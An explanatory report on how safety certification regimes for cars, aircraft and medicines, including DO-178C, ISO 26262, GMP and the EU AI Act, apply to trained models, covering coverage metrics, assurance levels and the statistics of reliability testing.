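# How Safety Certification in Cars, Aircraft and Medicines Applies to AI

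## How cars, aircraft and medicines are approved

In safety certification, the maker of a potentially dangerous product shows that it is safe enough to use. For cars, aircraft and medicines, the law prescribes much of the evidence, including brake and crash tests, analyses of what happens when a part fails, clinical trials, and records of how a factory made each batch. Depending on the industry and country, either a government body examines the evidence and issues an approval, or the maker certifies its own product and the government checks afterwards.

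These approval processes developed around parts whose every function is specified by engineers. More and more products now contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. A familiar example is software that recognises pedestrians in camera images. Learned components go through much the same approval processes as brakes, altimeters and vaccines.

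### Vehicles: approval before sale, or recall after it

Europe and Japan rely on type approval, in which a regulator approves a vehicle's design before it is sold. Each European Union (EU) country has an approval authority, and specialised test houses called technical services carry out the tests under its responsibility. A maker that gets approval in one EU country can sell the vehicle in all of them without further tests, according to the European Commission's *Technical harmonisation*.

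Scrutiny continues after approval. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) provides for periodic audits of production, unannounced factory inspections and a minimum number of checks each year on vehicles already on the market. Legislators added safeguards to address weaknesses in the older system. They also wanted tests for defeat devices (hidden functions that make a car cleaner in the laboratory than on the road) to stay unpredictable, since a maker can tune a car to a test it knows in advance.

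In Japan, mass-produced cars need type approval from the transport ministry before launch. The review covers both the vehicle's compliance with safety standards and the maker's quality control, and a national agency, NALTEC, does the testing (Hogan Lovells, 2019). Japan and Europe both use UN Regulations, the common technical rules that countries write under a 1958 treaty. There were 164 of these by December 2022, some on automated driving, and Japan had adopted about 100 into its own standards (*The Automobile Regulations*, 2023). Countries that apply the same UN Regulation recognise each other's approvals under it.

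The United States uses self-certification for cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards but does not approve vehicles. Under NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026), the manufacturer must take "reasonable care" in certifying that its vehicle meets every applicable standard, and must attach a label stating that it does. NHTSA has run its own compliance tests since 1968. A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must notify the agency within five working days, then tell owners and provide a remedy, usually free of charge. NHTSA can also order a recall.

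Equipment that no federal standard covers needs no certification, though a safety defect in it triggers the same recall duty. Existing standards set minimum performance and objective tests, but do not prescribe how a developer should train a model. In the United States, regulators may therefore not judge a learned component's behaviour until the car is on the road. The American and European systems overlap in part. European authorities also recall cars, and the United States requires official certification for emissions.

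### Aircraft and their equipment

Airliners need approval before they enter service in both Europe and the United States. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) each issue a type certificate for the design. The factory needs a production approval, and each aircraft needs its own certificate of airworthiness. Equipment such as a collision-warning unit can receive its own authorisation if it meets a published minimum standard, but fitting it to a particular aircraft still requires approval.

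The central legal requirement for aircraft equipment is that it must perform its intended function and must not introduce an unacceptable hazard. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* notes that the agency used these rules when software first entered aircraft designs and expects them to be adequate for trained models. However, the industry has no agreed method of showing that a trained model satisfies them. For now, the FAA works out the method for each project in documents called issue papers. A maker that wants to add AI to an already certified aircraft must have the aircraft certified again.

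### Medicines: the drug, the factory and its computers

A medicine needs several largely separate approvals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Commission or a national agency authorises the drug for stated uses, based on evidence of quality, safety and efficacy. The factory must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the binding quality rules for making medicines. European makers need a manufacturing licence and undergo GMP inspections, while American plants register with the FDA, which inspects them.

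The maker validates each computer system in the factory, which means documenting that it reliably does what its use requires. Inspectors ask to see the record, but no government body certifies the system.

An FDA warning letter of April 2026 illustrates how inspectors apply these rules to AI. According to DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), a drug maker had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and master production records. It had also shipped products without validating its manufacturing process, and staff told the inspectors they hadn't known this was required because the AI agent never mentioned it. The FDA cited two existing regulations, neither specific to AI. One requires a plant's quality unit to approve or reject such documents, and the other requires written production and process controls. Although the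 AI in this case produced paperwork, the same division of responsibility would hold for a trained model inside a production line.

### How the severity of a failure sets the rigour

Aviation and the car industry grade components by how severe a failure would be. These grades, called assurance levels, determine how much evidence each component needs. Regulators demand more evidence for a flight control, for example, than for a reading light.

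In aviation the grade is the design assurance level, or DAL. Engineers assign it according to what a failure would do to the aircraft and the people in it: A for a catastrophic effect, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no safety effect. Suppose a learned component reads a nose camera and warns the crew when they have lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. If it misses the mistake, the crew still have their charts, the lights and the controller, so safety margins shrink only slightly. That is a minor effect, which calls for DAL D. A false warning late in the take-off run is worse, because it could cause the pilots to abort the take-off at high speed. Assessors would probably call that major at least, and the component would need DAL C or higher. Silencing the warning above a set speed might bring the component back to DAL D.

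The appropriate assurance level also depends on the kind of aircraft. The FAA considers that DAL D may suit a small uncrewed aircraft, even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. It proposes to gain experience with AI in functions whose failure would have minor effects before moving to more critical ones.

Road vehicles use the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (lowest) to D (highest), which comes from the international standard ISO 26262. It combines three ratings for each hazard:

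- severity, from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones);
- exposure, from E1 (the driving situation is very rare) to E4 (it is common);
- controllability, from C1 (nearly everyone involved could avoid the harm) to C3 (few could).

The standard gives the result in a table, but the same result can be found by addition. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

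One hazard of automatic emergency braking is that the car brakes hard on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind. Deaths are plausible (S3), motorway driving is common (E4) and the lorry driver can do little (C3). The ratings add up to 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is ASIL D. Another hazard is that the car fails to brake for a stationary vehicle. The injuries could be just as bad (S3), but the failure matters only in the rare moments when a collision is close (E2), and a driver who should be braking anyway can often still react (C2). These ratings add up to 7, which is ASIL A. Engineering teams could dispute each rating, but on these numbers a learned detector that can trigger full braking must meet much stricter requirements for false alarms than for missed obstacles, unless the designers add an independent conventional part that limits the braking.

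Medicine makers have no such letters. They assess the risk to the patient and to the product from the severity of the possible harm, its probability and the chance that someone would detect the fault in time, and they scale the validation work to match. A vial-inspection camera photographs filled vials of an injectable drug and rejects those with cracks or particles. A wrong rejection costs the firm one vial, while a wrong acceptance can put glass into a patient. If the camera alone decides, the firm needs strong evidence, for example trials on vials with known defects and a comparison with trained human inspectors. If people re-inspect every vial the camera passes, a good deal less will do. (Draft Annex 22, a proposed addition to the European GMP rules, deals with AI models of this kind.)

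In all three industries, the grade depends on the function and the consequences of its failure. A trained model and a hand-written program that do the same job get the same grade, even if no one knows how to produce the evidence required for the model at that grade.

### Learned components and the data behind them

Most learned components in these industries are, or would be, frozen models, whose parameters don't change once they are in use. The FAA calls them "learned AI" to distinguish them from "learning AI", which keeps changing in operation and which the agency still considers a research topic. A manufacturer can examine a frozen model before release much as it would any other part. The FAA expects each retrained version to go through safety assurance again.

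Developers usually divide their data into three sets. They use the training data to adjust the model's parameters, and the validation data to make choices about the model, such as which of several candidates to keep or when to stop training. They use the test data for neither purpose, to get a fair estimate of generalisation, which is how well the model performs on inputs it was not trained on.

Keeping test data separate from validation data matters because the best validation score tends to overstate a model's accuracy. Suppose a firm trains twenty models, each of which would correctly classify 95 per cent of vials in the long run, and scores them all on 1,000 validation images. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score about 96.3 per cent on average, though it is no better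 than the rest. On fresh test data, it would score about 95 per cent. The word "validation" can also cause confusion, because drug inspectors and aircraft engineers use it to mean showing that a process or system is right for its intended use, not choosing between models.

In cars, learned components mostly interpret what cameras and other sensors detect, such as lane markings, pedestrians, other vehicles and sometimes the driver's face. Driverless cars depend on them far more. Aviation has moved more slowly. The FAA's example is ACAS X, the newest family of collision-avoidance standards, which replaced hand-designed scenarios with weighted risk models developed through machine learning. EASA (2026) says the industry is exploring AI in drone operations, predictive maintenance, safety data analysis and assistance to pilots and air traffic controllers. It expects near-term uses to be "incremental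 rather than dramatic". In drug manufacturing, learned components inspect vials and help monitor production. Drug companies also use models to produce evidence for their approval applications.

### Rules, standards and guidance

Three kinds of document, with different legal force, govern how cars, aircraft and medicines are approved. A binding rule is law, so a maker that breaks an American good manufacturing practice (GMP) regulation or a federal vehicle standard risks penalties. A voluntary standard is a technical document from an industry body, and makers have to follow it only if a law or contract requires it. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets its own rules and what it expects to see, but usually leaves the maker free to comply in another way.

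A standard carries more weight when a regulator accepts it as a means of compliance, meaning a way to show that a rule has been met. For example, no statute requires companies to use DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, but the FAA and EASA both accept it. A company that prefers its own method must persuade them that it is as good, and few try. EU product law has a more formal version of this. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a "harmonised standard", a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

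A standard that no regulator requires has only the weight that customers, suppliers and courts give it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which covers trained models in production cars, is a "publicly available specification". This ranks below a full international standard, and ISO already plans to revise it. An American carmaker could cite compliance with the specification as evidence of reasonable care, but NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, does not require it.

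### Where the EU AI Act comes in

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including many that serve as safety components in regulated products. Annex I of the Act lists the relevant product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A, such as medical devices. Section B contains the laws on vehicles and civil aviation, where the Act applies mainly indirectly.

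The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026 and kept this division. Only a few of the Act's articles apply in full to high-risk systems in Section B products. Under some of them, the European Commission must take into account the Act's requirements, such as quality criteria for training, validation and testing data, when it writes detailed rules under the vehicle and aviation laws. This is a weaker obligation than applying the requirements, although the European Union states in the preamble that the sector laws will in due course contain corresponding ones. EASA had already proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the Act.

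The Omnibus also changed when the high-risk obligations start. Those for AI in Annex I products now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, and those for the Act's separate list of sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, start on 2 December 2027. The 2028 date matters most for products in Section A of Annex I. For cars and aircraft, the timing depends on when the Commission writes the sector rules, and the amended Act sets no deadline for that.

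The laws on medicines appear in neither section, so a model that helps to make a drug or support its application for approval does not become high-risk by this route. A vial-inspection machine may count as machinery, a category that the Omnibus moved from Section A to Section B. But machinery law mainly protects people near the machine, so patients who receive the vials have to rely on GMP.

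## Why conventional software verification does not fit a trained model

Software does not wear out, so its failures come from mistakes people made when they specified or wrote it. Under DO-178C (2011), aviation's main standard for finding those mistakes, the developer writes down what the software must do, builds the program from that description and shows that the two match.

DO-178C does not cover whether the software's requirements are safe. Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* points out that the standard relies on a separate safety assessment to supply every requirement on which safety depends. If that list is complete, software that meets it is safe enough, so the developer only has to show that the software meets it.

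### From a requirement to tested code

Suppose a horn must warn pilots who are about to land with the wheels up. Under DO-178C the work goes roughly like this:

1. Aircraft engineers write the system requirement: warn the crew if the aircraft is low and the landing gear is not locked down. The safety assessment should catch dangers that no requirement yet addresses.
2. The software team turns this into high-level requirements that someone can test, such as "sound the horn when height is below 800 feet and the gear is not locked down". It then writes low-level requirements, detailed enough to program from. Reviewers compare each level with the one above, to catch misreadings and omissions.
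3. Programmers write the code and record which requirement each part implements. These links, known as traceability, run in both directions. A requirement with no code is a missing function, and code with no requirement is a function that nobody asked for.
4. Testers derive tests from the requirements rather than from the code, and include abnormal inputs such as a negative height. The tests catch code that does the wrong thing. A further check looks for requirements that have no test.
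5. A tool records how much of the code those tests exercised. This is structural coverage, and it should reveal code that the tests missed.

The last step exists because tests based on requirements cannot show that a program does only what the requirements specify, as NASA (2001) explained in a tutorial on the standard's previous edition. Suppose a programmer left in maintenance code that silences the horn, and the reviewers missed it. No requirement mentions the code, so probably no test runs it, and every test passes. The coverage report lists the lines that never ran, and the team then deletes them or writes the missing requirement and tests.

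The most demanding form is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A condition is a single true-or-false question, such as whether the height is below 800 feet, and a decision is the whole expression that combines the conditions. Under MC/DC, the tests must make every decision come out both true and false and show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Holloway lists what each design assurance level (DAL) requires, and the last column gives the fewest tests that would meet that requirement for a one-line horn program ("if low and gear not locked, sound the horn").

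| Level | Structural coverage required | Tests for the horn |
|---|---|---|
| DAL D | None | – |
| DAL C | Every statement runs at least once | 1 |
| DAL B | Every decision comes out both true and false | 2 |
| DAL A | MC/DC | 3 |

The third test can catch a mistake that the first two miss. If the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", the horn would still sound when the aircraft is low with its gear up, and stay silent when it is high with its gear down. Those two tests satisfy DAL B. MC/DC also requires a test in which only one condition changes, such as flying high with the gear up. The faulty horn would sound in that test, as it would throughout a normal cruise.

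The committee behind the standard would have liked to test all the logic in DAL A software, but a decision with ten true-or-false conditions has 1,024 combinations. The committee compromised on modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which often needs only eleven tests for such a decision.

### The counterparts in cars and medicine factories

Part 6 of ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard that defines the ASIL grades, has nearly the same chain, from software safety requirements through design and code to tests. It "highly recommends" covering every branch of the code from ASIL B upwards, and MC/DC at ASIL D. (A separate standard deals with hazards that arise without any fault.)

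Medicine makers also write requirements for their computer systems and trace those requirements to tests. Under Annex 11, the part of the European GMP rules on computerised systems, user requirements should stay traceable throughout a system's life. But factories buy much of their software and rarely see its source code, so they validate the installed system by testing its behaviour and usually don't measure structural coverage. A factory that replaces a conventional inspection camera with one that uses a trained model therefore loses less evidence than an aircraft maker that replaces conventional software with a trained model.

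### A trained network in the same chain

The learned component described earlier reads a nose camera and warns the crew when they have lined up with a taxiway. Its system requirement is easy to write, but its software requirements are not, because nobody can state in pixel values what a taxiway looks like in rain at dusk. Developers instead collect labelled images, which in effect become the detailed specification.

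Gaps in a specification of this kind are hard to find. A set of a hundred thousand images with no snow-covered taxiways can look complete until someone thinks to check for snow. A network could match every example and still be unsafe, so correctness no longer implies safety. Developers also need a written description of the operating conditions that does not come from the data, so that they can judge the data against it.

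Traceability also fails for a trained network. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, reviewed each DO-178C objective and judged it practically impossible to trace individual weights to particular functions. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, added that tracing to lines of code doesn't help either. The same few lines of multiplication and addition run whatever the network has learned, so an engineer could correctly link the taxiway requirement to every line without learning anything about how the network meets it.

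DO-178C has a rule for behaviour defined by data, such as a configuration table. The developer must verify all the behaviour that the data produce. That is feasible for a short table, but Dmitriev and colleagues considered it impossible for a large neural network.

Engineers can still test a network by showing it images and checking its answers, but they no longer have a good reason to assume that one test represents many. In the horn program, heights of 500 and 600 feet follow the same path through the code, so a tester can try one and concentrate on values near 800. By contrast, two photographs that look alike to a person may produce quite different calculations inside a network.

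### Full coverage of a network that is wrong

A very small network can show what happens to structural coverage. Its input, x, is an aircraft's position in metres to the right of the runway centreline, with negative values to the left. Its output should be within 1 metre of the aircraft's distance from the centreline, |x|, for positions from –10 to 10.

The network has three ReLU units (rectified linear units). Each computes a sum from its input and passes it on if it is positive; otherwise the unit outputs zero:

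- a = max(0, x)
- b = max(0, –x)
- c = max(0, x – 8)
- output = a + b – 5c

The first two units alone would give the right answer everywhere. Training produced the third by accident, perhaps because the data contained few positions more than 8 metres to the right.

The code is a short loop that calculates each unit's sum. An "if" statement keeps the sum when it is positive and otherwise replaces it with zero. A test at x = 5 gives sums of 5, –5 and –3, so the program keeps the first and replaces the other two. The output is 5, which is correct. This one test runs every statement and takes both branches of the "if". Since the "if" contains only one condition, MC/DC requires no further tests, and the network has full structural coverage by the standard of DAL A. But when the aircraft is ten metres off the centreline, at x = 10, the output is 10 + 0 – 5 × 2 = 0, which wrongly places it on the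 line.

If a programmer had written this mistake by hand, the code would have contained a line such as "if x is greater than 8, subtract 5 times the excess", and the coverage report would have listed that line as never run. The network's mistake is in its weights, which a code coverage tool does not examine.

Real networks behave similarly. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can reach 100 per cent coverage.

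### Neuron coverage as a substitute

An alternative to counting lines of code is to count the network's units, or neurons. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. They ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of fifteen networks. Line coverage was 100 per cent every time, so further tests could not raise it, while neuron coverage ranged from 0.3 to 33.1 per cent.

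Neuron coverage would partly help with the small network above. With a threshold of zero, tests at –5 and 5 activate two of the three units, so an engineer would know to look for an input that activates the third. A test at 9 would activate it and expose the fault, since the output is 4. A test at 8.1 would also activate it, but the output there is 7.6, within the permitted metre. All three tests would then have passed with complete neuron coverage, yet the output at 10 would still be zero. A neuron counts as covered however weakly the test activates it, and regardless of the other neurons' activations.

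Pei and colleagues built a test generator that found thousands of errors, but it searched directly for inputs on which several networks disagreed, as well as for neuron coverage. In three runs on handwritten digits, adding neuron coverage as a second goal reduced the number of disagreements found, in one case from 871 to 776, but made the inputs more varied. They argued that variety matters more than the count, since many errors can share one cause.

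Later experiments have mostly supported the claim about variety but not the hope that coverage would find faults. *D-Score* (2023) summarises earlier evaluations in which higher neuron coverage was associated with fewer detected defects and less natural test inputs. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) followed up work in which coverage-driven tests found fewer defects than a rival method that uses the network's gradients (how its output changes with small changes to the input). But the follow-up found that retraining with the rival method did not repair the defects that coverage-driven tests had found, so the two approaches seem to find different weaknesses.

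*Antidote or Placebo* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether coverage helps find faults in the transformer networks used for language. Any unfamiliar input tends to raise coverage, so the study compared inputs that caused errors with inputs that merely contained noise. Those that caused errors added only 0.32 per cent more coverage. Coverage did track the variety of the test inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and their spread across categories in 30.

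Researchers have proposed many refinements, including versions of MC/DC for neurons, but a regulator would also need a point at which coverage is complete. NLC, one of the most prominent newer measures, is based on how the outputs of neurons in a layer vary together, and it has no upper limit. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) concluded that NLC is not a coverage criterion. On this evidence, neuron coverage may help engineers notice when a test set lacks variety, but it cannot replace structural coverage in DO-178C.

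### The 2021 statement of concerns

In 2019 SAE International, a standards body for vehicles and aircraft, and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in aviation. The committee's first task was to find where existing standards failed. It published the result in April 2021 as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE AIR6988, EUROCAE ER-022).

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a set of slides for a later FAA meeting, lists three ways a trained model differs from conventional software. Its development starts from data rather than written knowledge. People cannot directly understand its design, whereas conventional software is designed so that other people can understand it. Unlike conventional code, the low-level design that training produces does not trace to functional requirements.

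The statement also raised concerns about insufficient training data, unintended behaviour and the difficulty of combining statistical performance figures with conventional systems. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional methods do not provide enough confidence on their own, and both EASA and the FAA endorsed its concerns.

Later work has confirmed this mismatch but narrowed its scope. Dmitriev and colleagues showed that a developer can meet every DO-178C objective for a frozen network at DAL D. They treat training as part of system design and give the finished network to the software team as a set of low-level requirements. DAL D has no objectives for low-level requirements and requires no structural coverage, so the traceability and coverage problems do not arise. This reading of the standard is legitimate, but it makes the network no easier to understand. It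 is acceptable because a failure of DAL D software has only minor effects.

From DAL C upwards, the existing objectives apply but do not fit a trained model. The committee has been writing a new standard to fill this gap with learning assurance, which means planned activities to find and correct errors in data and training. As of August 2025, the first edition was to go no higher than DAL C.

Expectations about traceability have also softened. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report meant to inform the FAA, still lists traceability as evidence, but only "where applicable". It gives more attention to whether the data are representative and whether the network handles inputs that were not in its training data.

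### Deterministic but opaque

A frozen network is a fixed calculation, like the one with three units above. At a 2025 panel reported in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace described this as "Same input, same output every time." Yet people often say that trained models are hard to certify because they are random. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* refers to the "evolving, non-deterministic nature of these algorithms". That may describe a system that keeps learning in service, but it does not describe most frozen networks.

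A model can sometimes give different outputs for the same input. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, by design. Rounding can also cause small differences, because it can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. On a computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) may differ in the sixteenth decimal place, and a parallel processor may not always add numbers in the same order. Engineers can remove both effects.

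People probably think a network's errors are random because of the way performance is reported. A network that is "95 per cent accurate" gets some images right every time and others wrong every time, so the percentage describes the mix of images in the test, not the chance of an error on each image. This matters for redundancy because two copies of a frozen network that receive the same image will make the same mistake, whereas two identical altimeters rarely break at the same moment.

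Opacity is a separate problem from randomness. A program that simulates a coin toss is random, yet anyone can read its code. A large frozen network is repeatable, which helps certification because an inspector can rerun a test and get the same result, but nobody can work out from its weights what it will do with a new image. This opacity makes requirements review and code tracing ineffective, and making the network more deterministic would not change that.

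### Verifying behaviour alone

Some engineers think the difficulty is overstated. Ford told the panel that Collins judges a feature by what it does and how it affects the safety of the aircraft, regardless of how engineers built it. He said pilots do not care whether it contains a neural network. The law partly supports his view, since it requires equipment to perform its intended function without unacceptable hazards and does not mention traceable weights. Collins and the FAA have also agreed on a method of compliance for a small DAL D network that recommends cruising altitudes. Cofer, also of Collins, notes that DO-178C already treats software at this level as a black box.

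At higher levels, the argument depends on how thoroughly engineers can check the behaviour. They could test the three-unit network at every centimetre from –10 to 10 metres, which takes 2,001 tests and easily exposes the fault. Someone who looked inside the network would need only four tests, at –10, 0, 8 and 10, because the output follows straight lines that bend only at 0 and 8. Knowing the implementation is therefore useful even when only the behaviour matters, because it shows which tests can replace the rest.

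Neither method works for camera images. There are more than 10^24,000 possible greyscale images of just 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades. Most are meaningless noise, but no one can write down exactly which of the others show a taxiway. Verification requires a specification of correct behaviour, and for perception that specification is incomplete.

Between these extremes, engineers can sometimes prove a property for a whole range of inputs. Cofer describes such a check on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. As expected, the aircraft always turned away from another flying dangerously close in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft already at the minimum distance. The analysts' tool needed access to the weights, but they found this without tracing any weight to a requirement, which supports Ford's view. Cofer thought that such evidence, together with a controlled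 training process, could support simple networks with a few numerical inputs up to DAL A. He did not expect complex networks, such as those that interpret images, to meet the objectives yet.

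## How much testing a safety target demands

When engineers cannot verify a component by examining its design, they can run it many times and count the failures. The number of runs they need depends on the failure rate they want to rule out, and each industry sets that rate in its own way.

A critical system on an airliner should cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that if a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies for 30 years, there is about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure. They thought the target reasonable because each aircraft has many critical systems. The target formally excludes software faults. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data because such methods "did not provide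 results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). But an aircraft with a learned component should be no more dangerous than one without, so 10⁻⁹ remains the natural benchmark.

For cars, the benchmark is a human driver, either the average driver, whose crash rate includes drunk and distracted driving, or a competent and attentive one, as in the UN rules on automated driving. In a medicine factory, the benchmark is usually the process the model replaces, such as people inspecting vials. Some existing processes are easy to improve on. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where even a moderately dependable machine might reduce the risk.

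### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a component fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 – p)ⁿ. The tester chooses n so that a component with this failure rate would pass with a probability of only α, often 5 per cent. Solving (1 – p)ⁿ = α gives:

n = ln α / ln(1 – p)

For small p, ln(1 – p) is almost exactly –p, and ln 0.05 is about –3. The tester therefore needs about 3/p trials without a failure for 95 per cent confidence. To show that a camera misses at most 1 per cent of cracked vials, for instance, the tester needs it to catch 299 cracked vials out of 299. Confidence of 99 per cent requires about 4.6/p trials. Carmakers sometimes accept 50 per cent confidence for components, which requires only about 0.7/p trials.

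Confidence in this sense describes the test. A component that just misses the target would pass by luck one time in twenty. This does not mean that a component that passes is 95 per cent likely to be safe.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the formula to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) estimates a nearly identical rate of 1.10 for 2025.

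One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to 578 million. A fleet whose true death rate was a tenth of the human rate would still have a 26 per cent chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. Estimating the death rate takes more miles than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

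Testing to the aviation target requires 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying nonstop about 340 years. In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli at NASA considered a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that 10,000 copies of a system would have to run for 114 years before testers could expect to see a single failure.

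Butler and Finelli, like Littlewood and Strigini, rejected the popular shortcut of fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Testing tends to reveal the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them achieves less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six experimental programs and found that exposing just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

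### What the formula assumes

The tests must resemble real use, with each situation appearing about as often as it will in service. A million miles driven in Phoenix, for example, are poor evidence about driving in snow. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another.

The trials must also be independent. Running the same test twice on a frozen model adds no evidence, and inputs that differ only slightly may add little. An hour of video at ten frames a second contains 36,000 images, but perhaps only a few dozen distinct situations.

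The third assumption is that the system does not change. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a bad fix can do unlimited damage to reliability, and that the only way to regain confidence seems to be to run the repaired program for a long time. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes an online discussion in which Strigini says Kalra and Paddock's argument is sound if failure-free driving is the only evidence and neither the car nor its use changes. Retraining makes this assumption especially doubtful because it can alter every weight in a network. A developer who retrains a model to handle snow cannot point to unchanged lines of code as evidence that it still handles rain. On a strict reading, the count of miles restarts at zero with each software version.

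### Ways to reduce the testing

Redundancy is one way to reduce the testing needed. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, the chance of failure in an hour is about 1 in 100 million, yet testers could check each program with only three million trials. But Butler and Finelli showed that, without independence, that chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

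Knight and Leveson had already tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict, probably because programmers find the same things difficult. Learned components have a similar problem, since two networks trained on images without snow-covered taxiways may well both fail in snow. Testing whether two versions fail together rarely enough takes about as long as testing the whole system.

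A monitor is a simpler part that can overrule the main one, such as a conventional limit on how hard a learned detector can make a car brake. If the detector makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one such error in 100,000, the combined rate of uncaught dangerous errors is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testers could check each figure separately. However, the monitor's figure must hold for the errors the detector actually makes, and fog might blind both. The argument is stronger if the monitor is simple enough that engineers can hope to prove it faultless, because a faultless monitor cannot fail at the same time as the detector.

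Developers can also count injuries or crashes, which are more common than deaths. At the 2013 rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, the formula requires only 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. To infer anything about deaths from these counts, developers must assume that a driverless car's minor and severe crashes occur in roughly the same proportion as a human driver's. A car that never has minor crashes but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at high speed would look much safer than it is.

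Earlier evidence can shorten the test too. A Bayesian calculation starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates those probabilities as results come in. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is either 0.5 or 2 per 100 million miles. Someone who thinks the two equally likely would need about 196 million miles without a death to become 95 per cent sure of the lower rate. Someone who started out 80 per cent sure of the lower rate would need 104 million, and someone who gave it only a 20 per cent chance would need 289 million. The amount of testing needed therefore depends on the starting belief, which needs its own justification, such as the record of a similar product.

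Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, studied what claims about reliability an expert's belief can support under cautious assumptions. Suppose an expert is 99.9 per cent sure that a shutdown system fails fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the times it is needed. In the worst case, if the expert is wrong, the system always fails. The probability that it fails the next time it is needed is then about 1 in 900, mostly because of the expert's 0.1 per cent doubt. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining several kinds of evidence would help, but not enough to demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

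Finally, testers can concentrate on difficult situations, since most driving is uneventful. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close once every 10,000 miles. If a driverless car gets through 3,000 realistic cut-ins without a crash, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it has fewer than one cut-in crash per 10 million miles. Ordinary driving would take 30 million miles to show the same. The result depends on knowing how often such cut-ins happen, and it covers only the hazards that someone thought to test.

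Poor performance takes far less testing to expose. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driverless system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 behavioural competencies they looked for and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. A few thousand miles of testing are enough to reveal a crash rate that high. The tests also revealed previously unknown unsafe scenarios.

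### Driverless fleets compared with human drivers

Once driverless cars are in service, researchers can compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, has published the most data. Its *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

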